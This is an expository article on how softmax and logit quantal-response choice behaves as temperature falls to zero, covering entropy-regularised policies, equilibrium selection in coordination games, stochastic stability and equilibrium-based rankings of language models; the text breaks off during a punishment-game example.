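# Zero-temperature limits of quantal response and softmax policies

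## Softmax choice, temperature and the limits in question

Softmax choice is a rule for choosing at random among options of unequal value. The agent chooses better options more often, but every option has a positive probability. A single number, the temperature T, sets how often the agent errs. Economists use the rule to model people who make mistakes in games, and call it the logit response, the most common kind of "quantal response". In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, the same rule is called a softmax policy, where a policy assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. Language models also commonly use it to pick their next word.

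As T falls to zero, the agent becomes an exact maximiser, the kind of agent that most theorems in game theory and decision theory are about. An exact maximiser is sometimes a good approximation to a softmax agent with low T. But lowering T towards zero can favour one equilibrium over another that looks equally good in theory, and there can be equilibria that no softmax equilibria converge to. In practice, agents also tend to have temperatures some way above zero.

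### The formula

Write v(a) for the value of option a. A softmax agent at temperature T takes a with probability

p(a) = exp(v(a)/T) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(v(b)/T) over all options b. Only differences in value matter, since adding the same amount to every value multiplies top and bottom by the same factor. Doubling every value and doubling T changes nothing either. So T carries the units of value, and calling a temperature "low" means little until one knows how large the differences in value are. Laboratory economists usually report the precision, lambda = 1/T.

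Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, explain the use of exponentials by starting from an older rule of the psychologist Duncan Luce, under which people choose each option with probability proportional to its payoff. That rule fails when payoffs are negative, and its predictions change when every payoff rises by the same amount, which ought to make no difference. Using the exponentials of the payoffs instead fixes both problems.

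With two options, the agent takes the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(gap/T)), where the gap is the difference in value. If the gap is 1, this probability is about 27 per cent at T = 1 and about 0.0045 per cent at T = 0.1.

At T = 0.1, an agent choosing once between two options whose values differ by 1 almost always picks the better one. But if it makes a thousand such choices in a row, it errs at least once in about 4 per cent of runs. If it instead faces 50,000 options that are each worse than the best by 1, their small probabilities add up, and it misses the best option 69 per cent of the time. The temperature needed to make errors rare therefore depends on the gap, the number of options and how often the agent has to choose.

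### Softmax as the solution of a maximisation problem

Nothing so far explains why an agent should randomise in this way. One answer is that softmax is itself an exact optimum, for an agent that values some randomness. The entropy of a policy π, H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a), measures how spread out its choices are: zero for a certain choice, log n for an even spread over n options. Suppose the agent picks π to maximise expected value plus T times entropy. Taking logarithms in the softmax formula gives v(a) = T log p(a) + T log Z, and substituting this for v(a) in the objective gives

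Σ π(a)v(a) + T H(π) = T log Z − T Σ π(a) log(π(a)/p(a)).

The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from p, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is never negative and is zero only when π equals p. The term T log Z does not depend on π, so the softmax policy is the unique maximiser and T log Z is the most the agent can get. T log Z is a soft version of the maximum, exceeding the highest value by at most T log n.

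Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, do the same calculation in a slightly more general form. In place of the entropy bonus they charge the agent T times its KL divergence from a reference policy π₀, which may be any starting distribution. The optimum becomes

p(a) = π₀(a) exp(v(a)/T) / Z,

with Z now the average of exp(v/T) under the reference policy. A uniform reference policy brings back the entropy bonus, up to a constant T log n. This version matters for language models, where π₀ is the model before further training. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a derivation of the same optimum with a Lagrange multiplier, and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) rests on the same identity as Schulman and colleagues.

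With fixed values, lowering this agent's temperature to zero eliminates the worse options and leaves the best ones in the proportions that the reference policy gave them. An option to which the reference policy gives no probability stays at zero at every temperature, however good it is. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, give an extreme case in which the agent picks a number between 0 and 1 and earns 1 for exactly one half and 0 for anything else. Under a uniform reference policy the chance of picking one half is zero, so the agent earns 0 at every temperature even though a reward of 1 is available.

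In a second reading of softmax, the agent does not intend to randomise. It adds a random disturbance to each option's value and chooses the option with the highest total. If the disturbances are independent draws from the extreme-value distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with scale T, the choice frequencies are exactly softmax. Goeree and colleagues note that economists more often interpret the disturbance as factors the observer cannot see, but that it can equally represent the agent's own misperception. These interpretations all give the same choice frequencies, so the results below hold under any of them.

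### Equilibrium among softmax players

In a game, the value of an option depends on what the other players do. A Nash equilibrium is a profile of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A strategy may be mixed, meaning that the player randomises over several options, which at equilibrium must all have the same expected payoff.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, replaced the exact best response in this definition with a noisy one. In a logit equilibrium every player makes softmax choices against the actual choice probabilities of the others. Writing u(i, j; p) for player i's expected payoff from option j when the others play according to p, the condition is

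p(i, j) = exp(u(i, j; p)/T) / Σ exp(u(i, k; p)/T),

with the sum over all of player i's options k. The probabilities stand on both sides, so a logit equilibrium is a fixed point, and a standard fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one at every positive T.

A prisoner's dilemma that Goeree and colleagues use illustrates how to solve the condition. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 12 and the cooperator gets 0. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 5p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + p less than defecting. At T = 2.5, the equation p = 1/(1 + exp((4 + p)/2.5)) has the solution p ≈ 0.16. At T = 0.25, p falls to about one in nine million, so play is almost at the Nash equilibrium, where both players defect.

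McKelvey and Palfrey proved that every limit of logit equilibria, as T goes to zero, is a Nash equilibrium. Zhang (2012) gives the argument in a general form in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*. Suppose a sequence of logit equilibria converges, as T goes to zero, to a profile that is not a Nash equilibrium. Then in the limit some player gives positive probability to an option j although another option k has a higher expected payoff, say by d. Expected payoffs vary continuously with the players' probabilities, so late enough in the sequence the expected payoff of k exceeds that of j by at least d/2. The probability of j is then at most exp(−d/(2T)) times the probability of k. That factor goes to zero with T, so j has zero probability in the limit, which is a contradiction.

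The proof requires the probability of choosing a suboptimal option to go to zero as T does, and some plausible noisy choice rules don't meet this condition. In Zhang's counterexample, a player makes a softmax choice half the time and picks uniformly at random the other half. Better options are still more likely, but each of the J options keeps a probability of at least 1/(2J) at every T, so the limit need not be a Nash equilibrium.

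The converse of the theorem does not hold, since McKelvey and Palfrey showed that logit equilibria approach only a subset of the Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium that is the limit of some sequence of logit equilibria is called an approachable equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey also showed that in almost every game, tracing logit equilibria continuously from uniform play singles out one approachable equilibrium, the limiting logit equilibrium.

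### The ratio of gap to temperature

A softmax player who is indifferent between two options chooses each half the time. Players in a mixed Nash equilibrium are also indifferent between the options they mix, but the equilibrium may require them to mix in very unequal proportions. How can softmax players get close to such an equilibrium?

In a game from Goeree and colleagues, two players each either insist or give way. If exactly one insists, that player gets 6 and the other gets 2; otherwise both get nothing. When the other player gives way with probability p, the expected payoff is 2(1 − p) from giving way and 6p from insisting. These are equal at p = 0.25, so in the symmetric Nash equilibrium each player gives way with probability 0.25. In the symmetric logit equilibrium at T = 0.1, that probability is 0.263, and the expected payoff from insisting is about 0.103 higher than from giving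 way. At T = 0.01, the probability is 0.2514 and the difference is about 0.011. As T approaches 0, the difference also approaches 0, but its ratio to T approaches log 3, or about 1.10, so the odds of insisting approach three to one.

The odds of choosing the worse of two options over the better are exp(−gap/T), where the gap is their difference in value, so the choice probabilities depend only on the gap divided by T. Many of the later cases depend on how this ratio behaves as T falls to zero. If the gap stays fixed, the probability of choosing the worse option goes to zero. If the gap shrinks in proportion to T, the odds stay constant, so the gap still affects the choice in the limit, where it is zero. If the gap shrinks faster than T, the probabilities approach one half each, even though one option is better at every positive T.

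| Probability of the worse option | T = 0.1 | T = 0.01 | T = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap fixed at 1 | 0.000045 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | about 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ |
| Gap equal to 2T | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Gap equal to T² | 0.475 | 0.4975 | 0.49975 |

Gaps that change with T arise whenever values depend on someone's future or simultaneous errors, because lowering the temperature changes the errors and so the values. Jhaveri and colleagues show that when an agent acts over many steps, its values differ from their zero-temperature limits by an amount of order T. Softmax divides values by T, so this difference may still affect the policy in the limit. They also show that if two sets of values differ by at most δ, the two softmax policies at temperature T assign probabilities that differ by at most the square root of δ/T, for any set of options. An error in the values therefore has no effect on the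 policy in the limit if it shrinks faster than T.

### Two ways to soften an agent that acts more than once

An agent that makes a sequence of choices has to value each action partly by what the agent will do later. Making such an agent softmax can mean two things, which give different agents. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares the two as models of human behaviour.

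One agent makes softmax choices over optimal values. The value of each action is its immediate reward plus the most that a perfect agent could collect afterwards, and noise enters only when the agent picks an action. Skalse and Abate call this agent Boltzmann-rational. It is slightly odd because it always plans as if it will never err again, even though it may err at the next step.

The other is the soft-optimal policy, which maximises expected total reward minus T times the KL divergence from the reference policy, added up over all steps (with later steps discounted if rewards are). In this agent's calculations the soft maximum takes the place of the best later value:

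V(s) = T log Σ π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/T),

where Q(s, a) is the immediate reward of action a in state s plus the expected, discounted V of the state that follows. The agent then makes softmax choices over Q, weighted by the reference policy. Its own future randomness, and the cost of suppressing it, are already in the values.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the difference with a choice between a direct train and a connecting route that is a little faster if one catches every connection. In a made-up numerical version, the direct train is worth 1, and the connecting route leads to a station with two platforms, one for a train worth 1.1 and one for a train worth 0. The reference policy is uniform. An agent with softmax choice over optimal values compares 1.1 with 1 and prefers the connecting route at every temperature. For the soft-optimal agent at T = 0.5, being at the station is worth only 0.81,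 so it prefers the direct train. It prefers the connecting route only when T is below about 0.144.

Both agents take the connection almost surely as T goes to zero, so the ambiguity doesn't affect the limit in this case. If the good connecting train is instead worth exactly 1, a perfect agent is indifferent between the routes. Softmax over optimal values then splits evenly between them at every temperature. The soft-optimal agent values the connection about T log 2 lower than the direct train, because it incurs a penalty for departing from a coin flip at the station. Dividing this difference by T leaves about log 2, so in the limit the agent takes the direct train two times in three. Both agents approach optimal policies, but the policies differ, and this difference carries over to regularised learning over many steps.

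A uniform reference policy and an entropy bonus differ by T log n at each step, where n is the number of options. The total difference is constant only if every state offers the same number of options and the number of steps does not depend on the agent's choices. Otherwise, the entropy bonus also rewards the agent for reaching states with more options.

### The limit of a property and the property of the limit

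A limit is singular when a property holds at the limit but fails at every nearby positive temperature, or the reverse. Softmax choice has a singular limit even in the simplest case, because the agent sometimes errs at every positive T but never errs at T = 0. This doesn't matter for the error rate itself, which falls smoothly to zero, but it does matter for a guarantee that holds only for agents that never err.

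In *Approximation and Idealization* (2012), the philosopher of science John Norton distinguishes the limit of a system's properties from the properties of a limit system, and uses simple solids to show that the two can differ. If a sphere of radius 1 is stretched into an ever longer capsule, a cylinder with round caps, its ratio of surface area to volume approaches 2, which is also the ratio for an infinite cylinder. If the sphere is stretched into an ever longer ellipsoid, the limit shape is again the infinite cylinder, but the ratio approaches 3π/4, about 2.36. The cylinder's ratio is therefore about 15 per cent too low for a very long ellipsoid, and further stretching does not remove the error. If the sphere simply grows without bound, the ratio goes to zero, but there is no infinite sphere to have that ratio.

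For softmax agents, the systems are the agents at each positive temperature T, and the candidate limit system is the exact maximiser. When a single option is best, the agents behave like Norton's capsule. Their probability of taking that option goes to 1 as T goes to 0, and an argmax policy (one that always takes an option of highest value) takes it with probability 1, so the maximiser describes a low-temperature agent well. This can fail when options tie. A softmax agent with a uniform reference policy splits evenly between two equally good options at every temperature, and therefore also in the limit. But an agent that always takes the first option is also an exact maximiser, and no such softmax agent behaves like it at any temperature.

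"The agent at T = 0" may therefore refer to a set of agents, and picking out one of them requires an extra condition. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness*, face this problem when they switch a learning algorithm from positive temperature to exact maximisation. They have to fix a tie-breaking rule by hand, and they warn that the maximising policy can jump when the estimated values change only slightly. A theorem about all optimal policies, or about some optimal policy, does not alone establish which optimal policies the softmax agents approach as T falls to 0.

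Each case raises three questions: whether a limit exists, which equilibrium or optimal policy it selects and what happens to the rest, and at what temperature it describes behaviour. A limit exists for soft-optimal policies in problems with finitely many states and actions, and Jhaveri and colleagues prove it is unique under a mild condition on the reference policy. In games, several logit equilibria can coexist at one temperature, so whether a limit exists may depend on which of them one follows. For two options with a fixed gap, keeping errors below one in a hundred requires T below about a fifth of the gap. When the gap itself changes with T, no such rule of thumb is available, and one has to solve for the agent's behaviour at its actual temperature.

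## A two-by-two coordination game: which equilibrium the limit selects

In a coordination game, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, players do well by matching each other. There are several ways to match, and each is a strict equilibrium, meaning that a player who deviates alone does worse. Nash's definition does not determine which one the players will reach. Reducing the noise in softmax play does not by itself select one either, because every strict equilibrium of a finite game is the limit of some logit equilibria, as Yi (1999) notes in *A Quantal Response Equilibrium Model of Order Statistic Games*. Near a strict equilibrium, every error lowers a player's payoff by at least some fixed amount. At low T, softmax players who expect play close to the equilibrium therefore respond with play close to it, and a fixed-point theorem then gives a logit equilibrium nearby.

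So all the strict equilibria are approachable, and selecting one takes a further rule, such as McKelvey and Palfrey's tracing from uniform play.

### Following a path from uniform play

At infinite temperature, payoffs have no effect and every player chooses uniformly at random. At a high but finite temperature, there is still only one logit equilibrium, and it is close to uniform play. Zhang proves this by showing that a change in the other players' probabilities alters a player's expected payoffs by a limited amount, which softmax divides by T. When T is large enough, the responses to any two different profiles are therefore closer together than the profiles themselves, and a map that shrinks distances in this way has exactly one fixed point.

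The logit conditions give one equation for each free probability, and T is one more unknown, so the equilibria normally form curves as T varies. In almost every game, these curves never cross or branch. One curve starts at uniform play, the only equilibrium at infinite temperature. It cannot stop partway or return to its starting point, so it must continue to T = 0, where it ends at a single Nash equilibrium, the limiting logit equilibrium.

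This argument doesn't show that T falls all the way along the curve. T may fall, rise for a stretch and then fall again. At the point where it starts to rise, the equilibrium on the path merges with another one, and at slightly lower temperatures neither exists. Gambit, a software package that computes equilibria, can follow the path through such points because it measures its steps along the length of the curve instead of in units of precision. *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (Hou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adapts this kind of path-following to games with sequential moves.

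People who gradually learn to make fewer errors cannot follow the curve around such a bend, because they would have to make more errors for a time. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) studies players whose precision rises as they adapt to each other, and finds that at a bend the process may end or jump to a different branch. The limiting logit equilibrium is still well defined in a game with a bend, but gradual learning need not lead to it. Bends can also occur in games with only one Nash equilibrium. *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023) gives examples, including prisoner's dilemmas, that have several logit equilibria at some temperatures.

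### A game in which the limit is not risk dominant

In *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*, Zhang and Hofbauer (2016) worked out which equilibrium the path leads to in these games. Softmax depends only on payoff differences, so every such game between two players, Ann and Bob, reduces to the following form, where Ann's payoff is written first, p and q are between 0 and 1, and c is positive.

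| | Bob: action 1 | Bob: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: action 1 | 1 − q, c(1 − p) | 0, 0 |
| Ann: action 2 | 0, 0 | q, cp |

Let x be the probability that Ann takes action 1, and y the probability that Bob does. Ann's expected payoff from action 1 exceeds her payoff from action 2 by y(1 − q) − (1 − y)q = y − q. Bob's corresponding difference is c(x − p). Ann therefore prefers action 1 when y > q, and Bob prefers it when x > p. The game also has a mixed equilibrium at x = p, y = q, in addition to the two strict ones.

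The classic criterion for choosing between the strict equilibria is risk dominance, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced. In a two-by-two coordination game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. Here the products are c(1 − q)(1 − p) for action 1 and cqp for action 2, so action 1 is risk dominant when p + q is below 1. The common factor c does not affect the comparison.

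Take p = 0.3, q = 0.65 and c = 0.25. Ann gets 0.35 and Bob 0.175 if both take action 1; Ann gets 0.65 and Bob 0.075 if both take action 2. The products are about 0.061 and 0.049, so action 1 is risk dominant. The logit conditions are

x = 1/(1 + exp((q − y)/T)) and y = 1/(1 + exp(c(p − x)/T)).

The left half of the table below shows their solutions along the path from uniform play. The right half shows the same game with c = 1, where all of Bob's payoffs are four times as large.

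| T | Ann takes action 1 (c = 0.25) | Bob takes action 1 (c = 0.25) | Ann takes action 1 (c = 1) | Bob takes action 1 (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With c = 0.25 the path leads to action 2, which is not risk dominant. With c = 1 it leads to action 1.

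At the start, Ann leans towards action 2, which is better for her by 0.15 against an evenly mixing opponent, and Bob leans towards action 1, which is better for him by 0.2c. When c is 0.25, Bob gains only 0.05 from action 1, so his probability of playing it stays near one half while Ann moves towards action 2. Once her probability of action 1 drops below 0.3, at about T = 0.18, Bob also does better with action 2 and follows her. When c is 1, Bob's gain is 0.2, which is larger than Ann's, and she follows him to action 1.

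Multiplying one player's payoffs by a constant does not change the Nash equilibria or risk dominance. Economists usually treat it as a meaningless change of units. It matters here because both players have the same temperature T, measured in units of payoff. Only the ratio c/T enters Bob's choice, so dividing his payoffs by four has the same effect as making his temperature four times Ann's. The limiting logit equilibrium therefore depends on which player has more at stake relative to their noise, even though the noise goes to zero.

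With c = 0.25, there is one logit equilibrium at T = 0.1. Just below that temperature, two more appear away from the path. In one of them, at T = 0.05, Ann takes action 1 with probability 0.998 and Bob takes it with probability 0.97. Players already coordinating on action 1 could therefore keep doing so at T = 0.05 and at every lower temperature. The path reaches action 2 because it starts from uniform play.

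The two players also get close to the limit at different temperatures. On the path to action 2, Ann's error rate falls below 1% at about T = 0.08. Bob's doesn't fall that low until about T = 0.016, because an error reduces his payoff by only 0.075.

### Where the selection switches

An approximate formula for the boundary between the two outcomes follows from a short calculation. Taking log odds in the logit conditions gives log(x/(1 − x)) = (y − q)/T and log(y/(1 − y)) = c(x − p)/T. Eliminating T leaves

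(y − q) log(y/(1 − y)) = c(x − p) log(x/(1 − x)).

Every logit equilibrium, at every temperature, lies on this curve. Near one half, the log odds of x are approximately 4(x − 1/2), so the curve is close to

(y − q)(y − 1/2) = c(x − p)(x − 1/2).

This is a hyperbola. One of its branches passes through uniform play and the other through the mixed equilibrium, so the path from uniform play normally cannot reach the mixed equilibrium. Completing the squares shows that the branches meet when (q − 1/2)² = c(p − 1/2)². As the parameters cross that condition, the branch from uniform play switches from one strict equilibrium to the other. The relevant solution has p and q on opposite sides of one half:

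q = 1/2 − √c (p − 1/2).

In the other solution, p and q lie on the same side, and the branches meet at a negative temperature. The path leads to action 1 when q is below the boundary and to action 2 when q is above it. At p = 0.3 and c = 0.25, the formula gives a boundary of q = 0.6. Zhang computes the exact logit value as 0.6005 and finds that the same straight line works well for five other kinds of noise.

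Close to the boundary, behaviour at moderate temperatures can suggest the wrong equilibrium. With q = 0.59, the path ends at action 1, but at T = 0.2 Ann takes action 1 only 44 per cent of the time, less often than at infinite temperature. By T = 0.125, she takes it 66 per cent of the time.

The formula also contradicts *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* (Turocy, 2005), which stated that in two-by-two games the path always converges to the risk-dominant equilibrium. Zhang located the mistake in the proof, which assumes that p and q are both below one half, a stronger condition than risk dominance. Under that condition both players lean towards action 1 from the start, and the path leads there for every c. Risk dominance requires only that p + q be below 1, so the players can lean in opposite directions, as Ann and Bob do. The limit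 is always the risk-dominant equilibrium when c = 1, and so in every symmetric coordination game.

Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, reached essentially the same result as Zhang and Hofbauer using a different method that covers a broad family of noise distributions. But Osawa (2025), in *Equilibrium Distortion with Dual Noise*, still cites Turocy's theorem as showing convergence to risk-dominant equilibria.

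The boundary has a simple, exact form under the noise in the logarithmic game, which Harsanyi introduced in 1973. Each player in that game maximises expected payoff plus T times the sum of the logarithms of the choice probabilities, whereas softmax players add T times entropy. The path leads to the equilibrium where the square roots of the two players' payoffs, in the normalised form above, have the larger sum. With c = 0.25 the sums are 1.01 for action 1 and 1.08 for action 2; with c = 1 they are 1.43 and 1.35. This rule gives the right answer in both versions of Ann and Bob's game. It puts the boundary at q = 0.6016, so it is an approximation for logit, though a close one here.

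*Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games* (Dong and Zhang, 2026) proves the square-root rule for two players with any number of actions, in games where all payoffs are zero unless the players match. The rule fails with three players. In the paper's counterexample, one outcome gives the players payoffs of 16, 1 and 1, and the other gives each of them 4.41. The square roots add up to 6 for the first outcome and 6.3 for the second, but the path leads to the first. The paper's method relies on the logarithmic form and gives no comparable rule for logit.

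### Options that nobody ends up choosing

At the start of the path, where T is infinite, players choose every option equally often, including options that make no sense. The probability of choosing those options falls to zero as T does, but they may already have affected which equilibrium the limit selects.

In Zhang's example, two players choose from the same list of actions. With two actions, a player who takes action 1 gets 5 against action 1 and 2 against action 2, while a player who takes action 2 gets 1 and 4 respectively. Against a uniform opponent, action 1 earns 3.5 and action 2 earns 2.5, and the path leads to action 1. With a third action, the row player's payoffs are as follows.

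| | Against action 1 | Against action 2 | Against action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Action 3 is strictly dominated by action 2, so an exact maximiser would never take it, and the strict equilibria are the same as before. But against a uniform opponent, action 2 now earns 4, action 3 earns 2.67 and action 1 earns 2.33, and the path leads to action 2.

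At T = 2, players in the two-action game take action 1 about 80 per cent of the time. In the larger game at the same temperature, they take it 19 per cent of the time and the dominated action 25 per cent of the time. Action 2 earns 7 against the dominated action, which makes action 2 attractive. By T = 0.5, players take the dominated action only about 2 per cent of the time, but they now take action 2 about 96 per cent of the time, and action 2 is a good reply to itself.

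Zhang (2016) proved the general theorem behind this example in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in normal form games*. In a two-player symmetric game, adding a single, suitably chosen, strictly dominated action can make the path lead to any strict equilibrium. Against the new action, the action to be selected earns a very large payoff and its rivals earn nothing. At uniform play, the new action is as common as each rival. As long as the new action remains at least as common as the rivals, it also earns more than they do, so no rival can overtake it along the path. The only Nash equilibrium in which no rival is more common than the new action is the chosen one. The proof covers logit and any other smooth noise rule under which better actions are more likely and inferior ones vanish with the noise.

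Even without dominated actions, larger games can have a limit that is hard to predict. In another of Zhang's examples, with three actions, action 1 is the best reply whenever the opponent plays it at least half the time, which is a strong form of risk dominance. Action 3 is the best reply to uniform play, but numerical tracing leads to action 2.

Copying an existing action can have the same effect as adding a new one. In the original two-action game, action 1 is the better reply when the opponent takes it with probability above one third. Suppose both players' lists contain three identical copies of action 2, which leaves their actual options unchanged. Uniform play then gives action 1 a probability of one quarter, so action 2 is better from the start, and the path leads to action 2.

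One could conclude that the limiting logit equilibrium is not a sensible guide to what rational players should do, since they would ignore relabelled copies and dominated options. Zhang defends the method as a description of how people behave, citing experiments that Cooper and colleagues published in 1990. In those experiments, strictly dominated strategies influenced which equilibrium people reached, even though those strategies were never the outcome. This evidence supports the direction of the effect, but it does not justify using the selected equilibrium as an impartial standard.

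### Rankings of language models

Liu, Gemp and colleagues at Google DeepMind met this difficulty in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), where they used the limiting logit equilibrium to rank language models. Public leaderboards usually give each model an Elo score computed from its average results in pairwise comparisons, and anyone who submits many similar prompts can shift that average. The researchers replaced the average with the equilibrium of a three-player game. One player picks a prompt, a second picks a model to win the comparison, and a third picks a model to challenge it. The first player is rewarded when the prompt separates the two models. A model's rating is the change in the second player's expected payoff from switching to that model at equilibrium.

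Such a game has many Nash equilibria, and the ratings depend on which one is used. Tracing a path from uniform play selects one, but uniform play gives every copy of an action the same probability as any other action. If a player has actions A and B and someone adds copies until there are b versions of B, the path starts with a total probability of b/(1 + b) on those versions, when it should start with one half.

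Liu and colleagues keep the tracing but start it from a reference policy that gives each group of identical actions the same total probability, rather than from a uniform policy. To find this policy, they define an "affinity entropy", a measure of spread that counts identical actions as one and similar actions as partly the same.

The researchers tested the method on 17 models and 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge. They then added up to 500 redundant prompts, chosen to put that model at a disadvantage. Its Elo ranking had fallen substantially by the time 250 were added, while its equilibrium ranking stayed at first place throughout. Tracing with ordinary entropy did not give stable rankings. The judge may well favour its own answers, as the researchers acknowledge, so the test is better evidence about stability than about which model is best.

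This removes the effect of exact copies, and the rankings degraded only gradually when the researchers added near copies. It does not remove the effect of dominated actions in general. Action 3 in the example above is not a copy, since its payoffs differ from those of action 2 in every column. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also gives ratings that copies do not affect, in games with any number of players, but it uses coarse correlated equilibria. These are joint distributions over everyone's actions from which no player would gain by committing to a fixed action in advance.

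### A population that keeps revising

Tracing calculates equilibria but does not model players moving from one to another. A different approach keeps T fixed and lets players keep revising their choices indefinitely, one player at a time. Errors occasionally move the group from one convention to the other, and the aim is to find where the group spends most of its time. An outcome is called stochastically stable if its long-run probability does not fall to zero as the noise vanishes.

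*Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability* (Sandholm, 2010) analyses such populations when everyone chooses between two actions. For example, ten people might play the original two-action game above against partners drawn at random from the group. At each step, one randomly picked person makes a softmax choice given what the other nine are doing. If j of the nine take action 1, action 1 earns 6j/9 − 2 more than action 2.

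The number k of people taking action 1 changes by at most one per step, so in the long run the group moves from k − 1 to k exactly as often as it moves back. Under softmax, the odds of choosing action 1 are exp(gap/T), where the gap is its payoff advantage. Multiplying these ratios together, one step at a time, gives a long-run probability of k proportional to

C(10, k) exp(S(k)/T), with S(k) = k(k − 1)/3 − 2k.

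Here C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of ten, and S(k) is the sum of the gaps on the way from 0 to k. S falls from 0 at k = 0 to −4 at k = 3 and k = 4, then rises to 10 at k = 10. In the long run, the group is therefore exp(10/T) times as likely to be unanimous on action 1 as on action 2. At T = 0.5, this ratio is about 500 million.

Action 1 is also the risk-dominant choice. Sandholm shows that in large populations the limit selects the risk-dominant action in every two-action coordination game with linear payoffs, the kind that random matching produces, under logit and a wide range of other noisy rules. When payoffs are not linear, the selected action can depend on the rule. Suppose action 2 is better by 1 whenever fewer than two thirds of the population take action 1, and action 1 is better by 3 otherwise. Action 2 is then risk dominant because it is the best reply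 over the larger range. If people err with the same probability however much payoff they lose, the population favours action 2. Under the logit rule, errors that lose more payoff are rarer, so the size of the advantage counts as well as the range, and the population favours action 1 because 3 × 1/3 exceeds 1 × 2/3.

The group may take a very long time to reach the favoured convention. To leave action 2, the group of ten has to pass through k = 3 and k = 4, which are about exp(−4/T) times as likely as k = 0, apart from the counting factor. The table shows the expected number of individual revisions before a group that starts with everyone on action 2 has everyone on action 1.

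| T | Expected revisions from all on action 2 to all on action 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 460 |
| 0.25 | about 630,000 |
| 0.125 | about 4.8 trillion |

At low temperatures, the time a group takes to switch from action 2 to action 1 grows like exp(4/T), because the switch requires a run of errors, each with a probability exponentially small in 1/T. The time to switch back grows like exp(14/T). Both exponents increase in proportion to the number of people. So at low T the long-run distribution puts almost all its weight on action 1, but a group that starts with action 2 will stay there for any period of practical interest.

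The selected state can depend on whether noise goes to zero or the population goes to infinity first. In some models of imitation with rare random changes, taking noise to zero first always selects a state in which everyone does the same thing, whereas taking the population to infinity first can select a mixture. Sandholm proves that the order does not matter for logit and similar rules. For a population of size N, T/N times the logarithm of each state's long-run probability approaches the same function whether T goes to zero first, N goes to infinity first, or both change together. If that function has a single highest point, the same state is selected in all three cases. The theorem concerns the long-run distribution, which takes longer to reach as T falls or N grows.

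Osawa describes a faster way to reach the same outcome. If the members of a large population make softmax choices after observing only one or two randomly drawn others, there is a single equilibrium at every temperature, and the population moves to it from any starting point. As T goes to zero, this equilibrium approaches the risk-dominant equilibrium of his two-action coordination game. The population cannot get stuck in another equilibrium, so selection does not depend on a rare run of errors.

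Repeated revision and tracing can select different equilibria even in the game between Ann and Bob. Suppose c = 0.25 and, at each step, one player picked at random makes a softmax choice against the other's current action. The easiest way out of joint action 1 is for Bob to switch by mistake, losing 0.175 in payoff, after which switching is Ann's best response. The easiest way out of joint action 2 is also a mistake by Bob, but he loses only 0.075. The pair therefore leaves joint action 2 more readily, and as T goes to zero it spends almost all its time on joint action 1. At T = 0.05 it is already there about 85 per cent of the time. In the logit equilibrium on the path from uniform play at the same temperature, however, Ann takes action 1 only about once in ten thousand choices.

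## A game with punishment: equilibria the limit never reaches

Every strict equilibrium of a finite game is approachable. Many games also have equilibria, sometimes a continuum of them, in which a player is indifferent between several options. Softmax players may approach only a few of these equilibria. Zhang gives a small example in which one player can punish another for failing to cooperate.

Player 1 either cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers player 1's payoff by a and raises player 2's by b. Player 2 decides in advance whether to punish a defection. Punishing lowers player 2's payoff by α and player 1's by β, but only happens if player 1 defects. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

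| | Player 2: punish defection | Player 2: never punish |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: cooperate | −a, b | −a, b |
| Player 1: defect | −β, −α | 0, 0 |

Let x be the probability that player 1 cooperates and y the probability that player 2 chooses to punish. Cooperating earns player 1 βy − a more than defecting does. Punishing earns player 2 α(1 − x) less than not punishing. The benefit b affects neither choice.

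If player 1 ever defects, player 2 strictly prefers not to punish, and without punishment player 1 strictly prefers to defect. So one Nash equilibrium is defection without punishment. If player 1 always cooperates, player 2 never has to carry out the punishment and is indifferent about choosing it. Deterring defection requires a punishment probability y of at least a/β, so there is a cooperative Nash equilibrium for every y from a/β to 1.

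### Why only three are approachable

The logit conditions for this game are

x/(1 − x) = exp((βy − a)/T) and y/(1 − y) = exp(−α(1 − x)/T).

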